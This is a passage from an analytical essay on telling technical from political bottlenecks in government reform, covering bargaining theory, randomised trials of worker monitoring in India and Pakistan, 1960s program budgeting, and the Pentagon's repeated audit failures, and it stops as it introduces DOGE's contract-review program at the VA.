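A can do better by giving up control of the money. If a bank that both sides trust holds the 8 and releases it when the reform passes, B has no reason to refuse. Software could make the payment automatically, but this reassures B only if A can't cancel the payment or empty the account. If A instead pays B in advance, B might take the money and veto the reform anyway.

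*The Political Coase Theorem* reports a laboratory experiment in which groups reached better outcomes when players had more ways to bind themselves, including when only some players could do so. The players faced simpler choices than governments do, but the experiment shows that commitment problems occur among real people and not only in theory.

A deal can also change who has power afterwards. Suppose B owns the only complete database of suspects, and A offers B a permanent say in how both agencies use it in exchange for a copy. Once A has the copy, A can ignore B, because B has nothing left to withhold. If B's director foresees this, B will refuse, even if A does not currently intend to cheat. B might accept if A received access that B could withdraw, rather than a copy.

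Fearon explains preventive wars the same way. A declining state may attack a rising one even if it doesn't expect an attack, because it fears the terms it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. The rising state would promise to be moderate, but nobody can hold it to that promise.

### Bluffing and disputes over shares

Fearon starts from the fact that war wastes resources, so there should always be a settlement that both sides prefer to war. He imagines two players dividing $100. Either can fight instead of bargaining, which costs each player $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole $100. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each on average, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

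Within that range, every extra dollar for one player is a dollar less for the other, so the conflict is distributive. A better estimate of each side's chances would show more exactly where the range begins and ends, but it would not determine a split within it. To choose one, the players need something like an arbitrator or a rule that they divide the money equally.

Fearon gives three possible reasons why they sometimes fight, and the first is private information. If both players are certain they would win, each expects fighting to be worth $80, and no split of $100 can satisfy both. If they shared what they knew, their estimates would converge and they would find a deal. But each wants the best share it can get, so each has a reason to exaggerate its strength, and sometimes to hide it.

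In 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at about even if it attacked at once. The Japanese had better intelligence and knew how much their army had improved. But the Russians would not have believed Japan if it had simply announced its strength, and explaining the war plan would have made the plan easier to defeat. The Russians offered no real compromise, and Japan attacked.

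Making communication easier doesn't make a state's warnings believable. If a warning would win a state better terms, the state has a reason to issue it whether or not it is true, so the other side learns nothing from it. A warning becomes believable when the state backs it with a step it would be reluctant to take if it were bluffing, such as mobilising troops or staking its leaders' reputation on the warning, but such steps can themselves bring war closer.

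If a minister offers to compensate two agencies for the cost of sharing files, both directors have a reason to overstate that cost. An AI system that interviewed them would collect the same inflated figures faster. The minister could get a more accurate figure from records the directors don't control, such as time sheets from an earlier exchange of files.

Fearon's second answer is commitment, a problem that can lead players to fight even when they know everything about each other. Suppose whoever attacks first has an 80 per cent chance of winning the $100. Attacking first is then worth $60 on average, so each player wants at least $60 to hold back, and the $120 they want in total is more than the $100 available. Both would do better with an even split than with an open fight, but neither can trust the other to keep to the split.

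Monitoring can help here if it makes a surprise attack less effective. If each side could see the other preparing and respond in time, the first attacker's chance of winning might fall to 60 per cent. Attacking first would then be worth $40, and an even split would hold without anyone to enforce it. This is one reason verification matters in arms control.

Finally, some stakes may be impossible to divide. The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne, which only one person could hold. Fearon finds this explanation less convincing, because the parties can usually add money or another issue to the deal, take turns, or draw lots. He notes that Mafia bosses have used lotteries to allocate construction contracts among their families. He suspects that domestic politics usually stops leaders from making such deals.

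Powell (2006) goes further and treats disputes over indivisible stakes as commitment problems. Two sides could draw lots for a throne at the same odds as a war and avoid the damage of fighting, but the loser would be tempted to fight anyway. If two agencies both want to run a joint database, a tool that calculated the fairest rotation would help only if the first agency to run the database handed it over on time.

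### Reforms whose winners are unknown

In all these examples, the players know how the change would affect them, but people often don't. *Resistance to Reform* (Fernandez and Rodrik, 1991) shows how this uncertainty can defeat a reform that most people would have liked.

Suppose a reform would give $20 each to 60 of 100 voters and cost the other 40 $20 each. Forty of the winners work in an industry that is certain to benefit. The other 60 voters work in a threatened industry, where 20 will find better jobs and 40 will lose out, but nobody knows which. Each of these 60 has a one in three chance of gaining $20 and a two in three chance of losing $20, an expected loss of about $6.67. All 60 vote against the reform, and it fails 60 to 40.

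Uncertainty can also lead voters to accept a reform that most of them later regret. But they then see how it has affected them and can repeal it, whereas if they reject a reform, they don't learn who would have gained. Fernandez and Rodrik conclude that uncertainty favours the status quo. They use this to explain why businesses in South Korea, Taiwan, Chile and Turkey opposed freer trade until authoritarian governments imposed it, and then became its strongest defenders.

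An accurate forecast would solve this problem. If each of the 60 workers knew their own future, the 20 winners among them would vote with the 40 certain winners, and the reform would pass by 60 votes to 40. The obstacle is a technical bottleneck, though it looks political because a majority votes no.

Such a forecast is hard to make. In Fernandez and Rodrik's model, workers discover how well they would do in a new industry only after paying to prepare for it, so the information may not exist when they vote. The workers also have to believe the forecast, but a government that wants the reform to pass has a reason to tell all 60 that they will be among the winners.

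The government could instead promise to compensate whoever loses. But Fernandez and Rodrik point out that after the vote, the winners are a majority and may decide not to pay. A forecast could ease this commitment problem by identifying the losers early enough to pay them before the reform takes effect, provided the winners agree to pay.

A forecast could also defeat a good reform. Ciccone (2001), in a reply also titled *Resistance to Reform*, argues that uncertainty sometimes helps reform to pass. Suppose 40 of 100 voters will gain $30 each and 60 will lose $10 each, and nobody knows in advance who will gain. Everyone expects to gain $6 on average, so everyone votes yes. If an accurate forecast had shown in advance who would gain, the reform would have lost 60 to 40. Ciccone adds that a reform passed under uncertainty may survive a second vote, because by then some of those who would have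 opposed it will have moved into the work it favours.

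## Checking the diagnosis against evidence before building a tool

A diagnosis usually starts as a guess about what people want. An analyst who thinks a lawyer is afraid of blame, when she is really short of time, will propose a new rule where software would have helped. Past behaviour is the best check on such guesses. Four questions help to find the relevant evidence:

- Is a cheap remedy already known and unused?
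- Does information alone change decisions?
- Does the same kind of tool work under some incentives and fail under others?
- Who gains from calling the problem technical?

Evidence to check the diagnosis may come from old records, a similar reform elsewhere or a small trial, and it usually costs far less than a new system.

### Messages that cities tested and then dropped

People who don't use a cheap remedy that works may not use a better one either. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 American cities ran between 2015 and 2019 with the Behavioural Insights Team, a British-based group that applies behavioural science to public services. Each trial tested a small change to a city's messages to residents, such as a simpler letter asking people to pay overdue traffic fines. On average, the new messages raised the share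 of people who did what the city wanted from about 15 to 17 per cent.

The cities could easily have kept using the messages that worked. Their staff had helped to design them, their lawyers had approved them, and the team tested only messages that a city could plausibly go on using. Each city also received a short, plain-language report afterwards. Over the year from March 2021, the researchers asked every department what it had done next. Departments had used a tested message again in only 20 of the 73 trials (27 per cent).

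The strength of the evidence made little difference to whether cities adopted a message. They did so after 30 per cent of the trials that found a statistically significant gain and 25 per cent of those that found no gain at all. Whether the city had already been sending something similar mattered much more. Cities kept a new version in 14 of the 21 trials that reworded an existing message, but kept the message in only 6 of the 52 trials that introduced a new one. The gap was 55 percentage points, while the 118 researchers, officials and others whom the team had asked for forecasts expected 11.

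DellaVigna and colleagues think the main cause of the gap is inertia. A department that posts a tax letter every year already has somebody whose job is to post it, and only has to change the words. A new letter needs somebody to take on the job. The cities that dropped new messages after the trials sent nothing in their place. Printing costs don't explain the gap, because it was just as wide for emails and other online messages. Differences between well-run and badly run cities don't explain it either, since it also appeared between trials within the same city.

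Evidence did affect which messages cities adopted when sending them was routine. Cities kept nine of the ten rewordings that had produced a significant gain, and five of the other eleven. The researchers also asked officials, including staff responsible for 25 trials whose good results had gone unused, what would help them adopt successful messages. The officials rated backing from decision-makers highest, and stronger evidence and reminders lowest. One said evaluation was an "extra" on top of people's regular jobs, so it didn't get done unless a manager expected it.

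If the cities had adopted every message that worked, the outcomes they targeted would have improved by an average of 2.7 percentage points. The researchers estimate that the actual gain was 0.9 points.

The cities would have neglected better letters written by an AI system too. A system that also scheduled and sent the letters might have solved the problem, because nobody opposed them. Some companies already use software that tests several versions of a web page and switches to the best one without waiting for anyone to decide. The cities' neglect is therefore evidence for building a tool that sends letters rather than one that only writes them.

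### Mayors who acted on what they learned

Sometimes decision-makers do lack information. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) tested this with 1,818 Brazilian mayors who were about to attend a convention for newly elected and re-elected mayors in late 2016. They invited 881 of them, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session where a local instructor summarised trials of reminder letters to taxpayers. In Peru, for instance, a simple reminder had raised tax compliance by 10 per cent, and one adding that most people pay on time had raised it by 20 per cent. Attendees received a short printed summary.

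About 38 per cent of the invited mayors came. Interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later and reached at least one official in 81 per cent of them. In the comparison group, 32 per cent reported sending reminders. Attending the session raised that figure by an estimated 10 percentage points.

This estimate applies only to the mayors who chose to attend. Across everyone invited, the increase was only about 4 points, since most stayed away. The estimate for attendees is also imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly zero to 21 points. But answers from the finance officials who ran the taxes produced almost the same estimate as the mayors' own answers, so it's unlikely that the mayors were just telling interviewers what they hoped to hear. Those officials' beliefs about the letters had also moved closer to the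 research, so the information had reached people who did not attend.

The session changed nothing about the mayors' pay, voters or legal powers, yet many mayors acted differently afterwards, as we would expect if the bottleneck was technical. The researchers can't rule out that some were responding to the idea of reminders, or to an implied recommendation, rather than the figures. Either way, the talk and leaflet gave mayors something they had lacked.

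A second experiment by the same team suggests that officials also want such information. The team gave 764 municipal officials, most of them mayors, lottery tickets for a trip to the United States and let them trade some for the results of studies on early childhood programmes. On average, the officials were willing to give up tickets worth about $36. Most then revised their forecasts of what such a programme would do in their own town, but about a quarter did not.

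In the American cities, staff knew the results and still let the letters lapse. The Brazilian session may have had more effect partly because it reached the person in charge. Routine may again be another reason. DellaVigna and colleagues reanalysed the Brazilian data and estimated that the session persuaded about 42 per cent of attending mayors whose towns already sent letters to adopt all the features it recommended, compared with 3 per cent of those who would have had to start sending letters. The 42 per cent estimate has a very wide margin of error, however, and a different model fits the data equally well.

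Before it buys a dashboard, an organisation can roughly test by hand whether a lack of information is holding up decisions. A clerk can compile the same information for a few decision-makers, and the organisation can watch what they do with it for some months. If they act on it, the dashboard is worth pricing. If they don't, the organisation should find out why before buying a tool that produces the information faster.

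### Three monitoring schemes

Weak incentives can also make good information useless. The clearest evidence comes from places that adopted similar tools under different rules, such as Seva Mandir's cameras in village schools and its clocks in Udaipur clinics. *Incentives Work* (Duflo, Hanna and Ryan, 2011) reports the school trial, which began in September 2003.

Each school had one teacher, so it closed whenever the teacher was absent. In 57 randomly chosen schools, a pupil photographed the teacher and the class at the start and end of each day. A day counted only if the two pictures were at least five hours apart and each showed at least eight children. The teacher earned 500 rupees for a month with up to ten such days, plus 50 rupees for each day beyond ten. Teachers in 56 comparison schools got a flat 1,000 rupees a month (about $23) and were reminded that they could lose their jobs for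 repeated absence, though Seva Mandir dismissed nobody during the trial.

Over the next 30 months, teachers were absent on 21 per cent of unannounced visits in the camera schools and 42 per cent in the others. After a year, pupils in the camera schools scored 0.17 standard deviations higher in tests. They were also more likely to move on to an ordinary primary school, which required passing an exam. Teachers in the camera schools did not teach less when they were present.

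The researchers could also separate the effect of the money from that of the camera. Late in the month, a teacher who could no longer reach ten days of attendance earned nothing extra by coming in, but the incentive returned on the first of the next month. Duflo and colleagues fitted a model to how teachers responded to these changes, then used it to predict attendance without a bonus. The prediction was close to actual attendance at the comparison schools. So the pay rule, which the camera made it possible to apply, can account for the whole improvement.

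Banerjee and colleagues traced the collapse of the clinic scheme through the official records. As nurses stopped coming, the records filled up with "machine problems" and "exempt days", while the number of recorded absences did not rise. Exempt days were for nurses supposedly away on official work, and only the local health centres could approve them. Reports of fieldwork such as surveys and immunisation had increased, though the number of official meetings had not, and nobody could check whether the nurses had done the work. When the researchers asked the health centres for their lists of exempt days, officials refused to share them.

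The head of the district had proposed penalising absence, so the health officials could hardly refuse, but they had to face the nurses' complaints. Cancelling a scheme that only required nurses to turn up half the time would have been embarrassing, so the officials found it easier to excuse them. Since everyone had followed the rules on paper, the head of the district had no grounds for disciplining anybody.

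Seva Mandir's control of both p and F in its own schools probably mattered more than the difference in job security between its teachers and the nurses. The teachers were on short contracts and many qualified applicants were waiting for their jobs, while most government staff are very hard to dismiss. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Encouraging Teacher Attendance through Monitoring with Cameras in Rural India* reports that in a survey of 3,000 Indian government schools, only one head had known a teacher to lose a job over poor attendance. But the clinic trial also covered some nurses on yearly contracts, and the effect on them had likewise vanished by the end.

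A larger trial in Pakistan had more mixed results. Government inspectors in rural Punjab are supposed to visit every clinic once a month, but had done so at only 23 per cent of clinics before the trial, and doctors were present at only 24 per cent. In 18 of 35 districts, chosen at random, the government replaced the inspectors' paper forms with a phone app. The app logged the time and place of each inspection and required a photograph of the staff present. The inspection results went straight to a dashboard for senior officials.

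Callen, Gulzar and colleagues (2020), in *Data and Policy Decisions*, checked 850 clinics. After six months, inspectors in the districts with the app had visited 52 per cent of clinics in the previous month, against 26 per cent elsewhere. After a year the figures were 34 and 24 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. There was no clear sign that staff attendance in general improved.

The dashboard itself did better. It marked a clinic in red if more than three of its seven staff were missing at an inspection, so the researchers could compare clinics just above and below that threshold. Doctors were later present at 41 per cent of the flagged clinics and 24 per cent of the others. The true gain could be anywhere from about 2 to 34 percentage points, and there was none for less senior staff. Officials had the same powers and much the same data for both groups of clinics. The red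 mark drew their attention to a clinic, and that seems to have been enough to make some officials act on doctors' absences.

Local politics may have altered the app's effect. An earlier version of the study, Callen, Gulzar and colleagues' *The Political Economy of Health Worker Absence*, reported that the effect was concentrated in constituencies with competitive elections. Doctors were present at 40 per cent of clinics in those constituencies and almost always absent where one side dominated. Doctors who knew their local member of parliament were present on about 24 per cent of visits, compared with 44 per cent for the rest. The researchers took this as a sign that politicians hand out undemanding jobs as favours.

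The 2020 paper still finds that the red marks had less effect in constituencies with little competition, but it is more cautious and calls this speculative. The mechanism is plausible, though, because senior officials can recommend pay cuts or transfers only through a slow process in which, by several accounts, elected politicians interfere. Where a politician protects a doctor, F is close to zero no matter how many red marks appear on the screen.

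### Who gains from a technical diagnosis

Evidence about past tools often comes from people who want to supply the next one, so it helps to know what they stand to gain. Some funders pay for only one kind of solution. In FedScoop's *When philanthropy mandates AI solutions, taxpayers pay the price*, a co-founder of the US Digital Service, a federal technology team, complains that grants with conditions attached are pushing reformers "toward a single answer". This is one insider's opinion, but examples are easy to find. In 2026, Google's charitable arm offered $30 million through the *Google.org Impact Challenge* to non-profits, social enterprises and universities helping governments with "generative and agentic AI". Winners would also get free help from Google's AI experts.

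A fund for AI projects is reasonable, and some of the projects may be excellent. But a charity that studied its county's school buses and concluded that the county needed one official in charge of them would have had no project to submit. Applicants learn to describe their problems as ones that need AI, and after a few rounds the list of winners makes it look as if most public problems do.

Vendors have a direct interest in how a problem is diagnosed. *AI in government* (Lewis, 2026), a commentary for the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, argues that because the US government outsources most of its IT work, it tends to let contractors define the problem too. Budget rules make this worse. Agencies often cannot keep what they save and may face penalties for not spending their full budget, so they have little reason to choose a cheap remedy.

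Lewis's example is the office that handles federal pensions. It could use AI to extract data from scanned retirement files, but the originals are on paper, underground in Boyers, Pennsylvania, and somebody still has to fetch them by hand. Even if the software did everything the vendor claimed, it would barely shorten the wait, because it wouldn't speed up the fetching.

A low price doesn't show that an agency needs a tool, either. Tech Policy Press's *Discount AI Brings Premium Risks to Public Procurement* criticises a deal that gave US agencies access to commercial AI for $1, arguing that it tightens the companies' hold on government and leaves staff with the work of learning the tools. The piece is polemical, but a company that sells for a dollar presumably expects to earn something later. And when a tool is nearly free, an agency can buy it without having to ask whether it needs it.

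Officials gain from launching a tool. Lewis describes leaders under pressure to "use AI" without a clear idea of the problem they are meant to solve. A new system also lets an official show that something is being done without confronting a colleague, a union or a politician. Officials also get credit early. The Udaipur clocks and the Punjab app would both have looked successful after six months, but within another year their effects had faded or shrunk. Two useful questions are therefore who will run the tool in its third year and what result would persuade its sponsors to stop.

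Calling a problem political can be just as self-serving as calling it a data problem. A manager who would rather not be measured can dismiss a good tool as naive, and a consultant who sells reorganisations has as much reason to blame bad incentives as a software company has to blame bad data.

### How the answers can mislead

A remedy may go unused because nobody with the power to use it has heard of it. Two-thirds of the comparison towns in Brazil sent no tax reminders. Many mayors did not know about the letters, though an observer could easily have concluded that they were afraid of annoying voters. Researchers had known about them for twenty years before the convention, since the earliest trial that the instructor cited dated from 1996. Anyone diagnosing such a failure needs to find out whether the person who would have to act knows about the remedy, and whether it would work in that person's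 town. Counting only exact copies of a remedy can also make people look more neglectful than they are. In 22 per cent of the American trials, staff said that the city had used the idea elsewhere or gone on to run trials of its own.

Giving people information may not change what they do, even if a lack of information was the problem, because it may reach the wrong person or come from someone they do not trust. The Brazilian mayors got theirs from their own national association, working with well-known universities. A success can also mislead if the decision was easy. The mayors' 45-minute talk was about reminder letters, which Hjort and colleagues chose partly because they are cheap and uncontroversial. The researchers warn that better information may not lead as readily to policies that are expensive, technically difficult or politically sensitive.

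When a monitoring scheme collapses, a shortage of staff can look like a lack of will. *Deal with the Devil* describes an Indian reform that produced better attendance data for health centres. Officials at every level, including those who had started the reform, were reluctant to use the data to enforce the rules because they feared trouble with their staff. They had some reason to worry, since staff at the monitored centres became less satisfied with their jobs and the centres found it harder to recruit nurses, laboratory technicians and pharmacists. An official who overlooks absences may be protecting friends, or may have concluded that a nurse who comes half the time is better than no nurse. In the second case, higher pay or a tool that lets a clinic manage with fewer people would do more good than stricter monitoring.

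The cause of the decline in Punjab's inspections is also uncertain. The trial's 117 inspectors had to cover 2,496 clinics, about 21 each per month, alongside their other duties. They may have lost interest once the novelty wore off, or been unable to keep up. More software does not always relieve such overload. Pahlka (2024) told a US Senate committee that AI could lighten the burden on government employees, "but not without the workforce we need", meaning people who understand both the existing systems and the policy's goals.

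Finally, a person with something to sell may be right. A company that makes leak detectors profits when a family believes it has a leak, and sometimes the family does have one. The seller's interest is a reason to judge the diagnosis by evidence the seller did not produce, such as an independent trial or the customer's own meter readings.

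## Budgets and accounts: from 1960s program budgeting to the Pentagon audit

Public money is the first full case to diagnose this way. Governments tried to improve budgets through better calculation long before they had AI.

### Program budgeting and its end

In August 1965, President Lyndon Johnson told most US government agencies to adopt the Planning-Programming-Budgeting System (PPBS), which Robert McNamara's Defense Department had used since 1961. An ordinary budget lists what each bureau will spend on things like salaries, travel and equipment. PPBS grouped spending by purpose, whichever bureau spent the money, so that officials could compare ways of reaching the same goal. In defence, it put the Air Force's bombers and missiles beside the Navy's missile submarines, because all of them were meant to deter a nuclear attack. Agencies had to write memoranda on their main choices, estimate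 costs and results several years ahead, and study the hardest questions in detail.

A 1966 study at the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare is an example of what the system computed. Analysts divided the cost of each health programme by the number of deaths it would prevent. Persuading people to wear seat belts cost an estimated less than $100 per death prevented, and a programme against cancer of the colon and rectum more than $40,000.

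The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky was the best-known critic of this approach. In *The Politics of the Budgetary Process* (1964), he described how officials made federal budgets in practice. An agency asked for somewhat more than it had received the year before, the president's budget office trimmed the request, and congressional committees argued over the change. Wildavsky thought the resulting budget was a settlement between interests that reflected whose preferences had won, and that no calculation could prove a different settlement correct.

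Even exact figures in the health study could not have settled the distributive conflict over how much to take from cancer patients, who are mostly old, to protect drivers, who are often young. Wildavsky also expected PPBS to make such conflicts harder to settle. Two members of Congress can agree to give a bureau $10 million while disagreeing about what the bureau is for, but a budget organised by purpose makes them argue about the purpose first.

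In June 1971, the budget office told agencies that they no longer had to submit the memoranda, plans and studies, which ended PPBS in most of the government. In *A Death in the Bureaucracy* (1973), the budgeting scholar Allen Schick blamed its failure on the gap between the analysts and the people who put budgets together. Congress had also kept voting money in its old categories, so agencies still needed figures in that form.

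Part of the failure was technical, because most agencies had few trained analysts and poor data. Wildavsky complained in 1969 that nobody knew how to do program budgeting. AI systems could now draft the memoranda and many of the studies in days, but the studies would reach the same committees, which would have no more reason to use them than before. PPBS lasted much longer in the Defense Department, where a secretary who wanted the analysis could impose its results on the armed services' budget requests.

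### What the Pentagon's auditors cannot check

The Defense Department, also called the Department of War since 2025, has never passed an audit of its accounts as a whole, even though accounts look more technical than budgets. A warehouse holds a definite number of engines, and nobody has to settle a conflict of interests before counting them. The department is the only one of 24 large federal agencies that has never passed, according to *DOD Financial Management* (Khan, 2026). Khan is a director at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress.

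The department's inspector general (DoW OIG) is responsible for the annual audit. An auditor checks whether financial statements give a fair picture and then issues an opinion. In a short guide, DoW OIG (2026) explains the kinds of opinion the department's various funds and agencies received:

- A clean opinion means that the statements are fair and follow accounting standards.
- A qualified opinion means that most of the statements look good, but the auditors could not fully verify one or more areas.
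- A disclaimer means that the auditors could not get enough information to complete the audit.

A disclaimer means that the department can't prove its figures, not necessarily that money is missing. A material weakness is a flaw in the department's own checks serious enough that its financial statements could be wrong without managers noticing.

In November 2026 the department failed its audit for the ninth year in a row. Jules Hurst, the department's chief financial officer, said that 14 of its 25 parts with their own financial statements had passed, up from 11 a year earlier (Stone, 2026, *Pentagon fails ninth straight audit despite progress in organizing finances*).

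DoW OIG's *The FY 2025 DoW Financial Statement Audit Explained* (2026) lists ten of the previous year's 26 material weaknesses under management and property, six under IT, and ten under accounting. In the second half of that year, the department's accounting adjustments totalled more than $859 billion, and many lacked documents showing why they were needed. DoW OIG's web page *DoW Financial Statement Audit* describes each weakness. The department left the F-35 fighter programme's assets off its statements because it could not get reliable data about them, and it reported $18.9 billion as spent when it was not.

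Nobody seems sure how many financial systems the department has. Stone's article puts the number at 149, while the inspector general's report counts 297 major ones and the office's web page more than 426. The definitions may differ, but one of the 26 weaknesses is that the department can't produce a complete and accurate list.

### Where the chain breaks

The chain here starts with a record, such as a storekeeper's entry for a spare part. A check finds an error in the record, a manager decides to fix the cause of the error, someone makes the repair, and the accounts become reliable.

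Better tools clearly help at the start. When the Army buys something from a Navy fund, each side records the sale, and the department has to match the two entries and remove them from its combined accounts. Software can match the entries and search for the receipts that auditors request. Past audits also suggest that some bad decisions came from missing information, because people acted once they knew what they had. Khan reports that between 2019 and 2023 parts of the department found more than $16 billion worth of untracked property. The audit also led the department's supply agency to fill about 59,000 overdue orders, worth $287 million.

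The chain is weaker at the step where managers have to fix the causes. Auditors sent the department 2,485 written findings for fiscal 2025, and 1,911 of them repeated findings from earlier years. The inspector general counted 622 that auditors had first issued in 2018 and reissued seven times since, and 929 that had no repair date. In the terms used earlier, p is already high for these problems, because auditors notice them every year. A tool that found more of them would add to a backlog that managers are not clearing.

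Some of the delay comes from limited capacity. The department plans to retire 39 outdated systems by the end of fiscal 2027 and at least 13 later, which would resolve at least 343 known deficiencies. Replacing an accounting system that thousands of people use takes years, even when the manager is eager to do it. AI that writes and tests software could shorten that work.

But F also looks low, because failing the audit has not visibly cost the department money. The department was spending more than $1 trillion a year by its eighth disclaimer, and the president then requested $1.5 trillion for fiscal 2027, an increase of 44 per cent.

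The chief financial officer, also called the comptroller, cannot impose a penalty either. GAO's *DOD Fiscal Management*, published on 30 November 2026, found that no document gives the comptroller authority to enforce financial or fraud policy, or to hold the Army, Navy and Air Force to account for their finances. The body meant to lead financial management over the long term had been inactive since September 2025. Another official was supposed to co-lead fraud prevention but had never done so. *Pentagon comptroller lacks authority to enforce fraud-prevention policies, watchdog finds* (Oliverio, 2026) summarises the findings as showing that none of the responsible bodies has enough authority to enforce the policies.

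The conflict probably arises because an Army office that gives up a system it knows well bears the cost and disruption of the change, while much of the benefit goes to the department as a whole. If the office refuses, the comptroller can only ask again. The secretary could settle the matter with a signed order, so the obstacle is a political bottleneck. Even a perfect fraud detector would not remove it. GAO's *Fraud Risks in Defense IT Systems Are Costing Taxpayers Billions* puts the department's losses to fraud at as much as $11 billion from fiscal 2017 to 2024. Software might find many more suspect payments, but somebody would still need the power to make an unwilling service tighten its rules.

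### The plan to pass by 2028

A law requires the department to get a clean audit opinion by the end of 2028. Until recently, it tried to do this by repairing its internal controls, the routine checks that stop errors from entering the accounts. An auditor who trusts a shop's controls can count a few shelves and accept the records for the rest, but otherwise has to count far more of the stock. In 2026 the department decided to rely less on repaired controls and more on direct counts and documents. "Passing the audit, not perfection" is the goal given in the inspector general's guide.

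According to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Says Clean Audit Opinions Will Cover Majority of Its Assets* (2026), which relays its announcement, the department invested $200 million in AI agents and advanced automation. It also sent more than 300 auditors from the Defense Contract Audit Agency, who normally examine what contractors charge, to check stocks in warehouses around the world. Hurst credits them with closing gaps in the F-35 records. A new central task force runs the audit effort, and the department is merging its 25 financial statements into eight. It says clean opinions will cover more than 56 per cent of its assets by February 2027, for the first time.

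That figure includes opinions the department expected but had not yet received in November. It is also a poor measure of how well the department accounts for weapons and supplies. Physical assets such as ammunition, vehicles and buildings make up $1.3 trillion of the department's $4.7 trillion in assets. Military pension and retiree health funds hold much of the rest in Treasury securities, which are far easier to verify than spare parts. The clean opinion the department announced in November was for one of those health funds. The improvements it expected by February were for a Navy business fund and three defence agencies. They did not include the main accounts of the Army, Navy or Air Force.

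In testimony to a House subcommittee in May 2026, Khan called the renewed effort encouraging but warned that the department would put off fixing key controls for at least two years. The direct method is also expensive; the department expected to spend $1.7 billion on audit support in fiscal 2027. Khan added that the pressure to pass might tempt people to skip necessary steps. The inspector general likewise expects that the department could get a clean opinion while material weaknesses remain.

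So the department could reach its target without fixing the failure at the repair step. Whether that matters depends on the audit's purpose. If Congress mainly wants assurance that the year-end totals are right, counting everything provides it. But a commander who needs a part in March depends on the daily records, which stay unreliable until somebody repairs the controls.

### Tools and effort in the Marine Corps

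The Marine Corps is the only armed service that has passed its audit, with clean opinions for fiscal 2023, 2024 and 2025. It follows the same rules and reports to the same secretary as the other services, so it is the best available comparison.

It did change its tools. In October 2021 it moved to the Defense Agencies Initiative, an accounting system that about 30 parts of the department were using by November 2024. The system may well have been necessary, but it does not seem to have been enough, since only 11 of the department's separately audited bodies had clean opinions that year. (Some of the system's users do not have audits of their own.)

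The Marines also had more time, because their first successful audit covered two years instead of one. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Marine Corps Passes FY23 Audit* says this gave them a chance to stabilise the new system, and it also credits the work of hundreds of Marines and civilians. According to Khan, the auditors made more than 70 site visits and tested about 26 million assets, with extensive physical counts of equipment and ammunition. Because the auditors could not rely on the Corps' controls, people had to do by hand much of the work that good controls would have made unnecessary. Seven material weaknesses remain, three of them in IT.

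AI's part in the audit looks small. Particle News' *Marine Corps Secures Third Straight Clean Audit*, an automated news summary, reports that Marine leaders credit automation and early AI tools with reducing manual work, and that one tool saved about 20,000 hours. That is a useful saving, roughly a year's work for ten people, but the audit took hundreds of people.

Others credit leadership. Eckstein's *Marines pass full financial audit, a first for any US military branch* reports that Michael McCord, then the Pentagon's comptroller, praised the Marine commandant, General Eric Smith, for "leadership and effort". Senator Roger Wicker, chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, attributes the result to leadership and "an exemplary culture of accountability" in his office's *Chairman Wicker Applauds U.S. Marine Corps Passing Third Consecutive Audit* (2026). He then urges the Army, Navy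 and Air Force to speed up by quickly spending $350 million on AI and related tools. If his explanation of the Marines' success is right, the money addresses only part of what the other services lack.

Congratulations from officials are weak evidence about causes, since people tend to praise leaders after any success. The record of what the Marines did is better evidence, and it shows that commanders kept large numbers of people on the task for years. But the Marine Corps holds just over 1 per cent of the department's assets. A service that size can send people to check nearly everything, which an equally determined Army might not manage. Because leadership, effort and small size were all present, this one case can't show how much each contributed.

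There is also a good argument for AI here. If the Marines passed their audit by manual labour that the larger services can't afford, then software that finds documents and matches transactions could let those services use the same method. It would help less with the physical counts, which need people in warehouses, or perhaps tags and sensors on the stock.

### What AI can take credit for

Some gains from software are fairly clear. GAO estimates that the department avoided at least $5.5 billion in improper payments between 2020 and June 2023 by expanding its use of Advana, a platform that links its databases. The data analysis may or may not have involved AI in the current sense, but it shows how software can help when the remaining steps are easy. If the software flags a payment before it goes out, the office about to make the payment can stop it. The inspector general also credits the department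 with using technology to handle routine tasks, detect errors and identify invalid transactions.

It is unclear whether the AI tools caused the rise from 11 clean opinions to 14, because they arrived along with the contract auditors, the central task force, more money for audit support and a new method of testing. The published figures show no part of the department that got only the tools or only the other changes. The tools or any of the other changes might have produced the improvement, and some of the opinions might have improved anyway, because agencies had been working on their accounts for years.

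The department could find out by introducing the tools in stages. Suppose it has 40 similar supply depots, all with visiting auditors, and gives the new software to 20 chosen at random. After six months, it could compare how many records match what is on the shelves and how many hours each depot spent on the work. After two years, it could check whether the errors had come back. The second check matters because the monitoring schemes in Udaipur and Punjab looked much better in their first months than they did later.

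The secretary could test the other half of the diagnosis by giving the comptroller power to withhold funds from an office that misses an agreed repair date. If old audit findings then begin to close without new software, a lack of authority was the main obstacle. If they stay open because offices lack programmers or accountants, the problem is capacity, and AI may be a good way to supply some of it.

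### Software that recommends cuts

Tools that recommend where to cut spending are closer to PPBS than to an audit. Many American cities use priority budgeting, in which staff list every city service, estimate its cost, and score it against goals the council has chosen. Olympia, Washington, has used AI to help with this. The software can speed up the listing and scoring, and flag services that cost a lot and contribute little to those goals.

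This is useful when a council doesn't know what its services cost. Suppose the software flags a swimming pool that costs $400,000 a year and scores badly. If councillors had believed the pool paid for itself, they might raise the entry fee at the next meeting. If they already knew about the loss and kept the pool open because its users vote, a more accurate score won't change their decision. The scores also depend on the goals and their weights, and Wildavsky thought no calculation could choose those. A council can still gain from stating its goals openly, because residents can then see which services it protects for other reasons.

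In 2025, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team that President Trump had set up, looked for contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) could cancel. The VA runs hospitals and clinics for former members of the US armed forces. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer working for DOGE, wrote a program that used a commercial language model to read contracts and label the expendable ones "munchable". ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, obtained the code and the results and published its findings that June.

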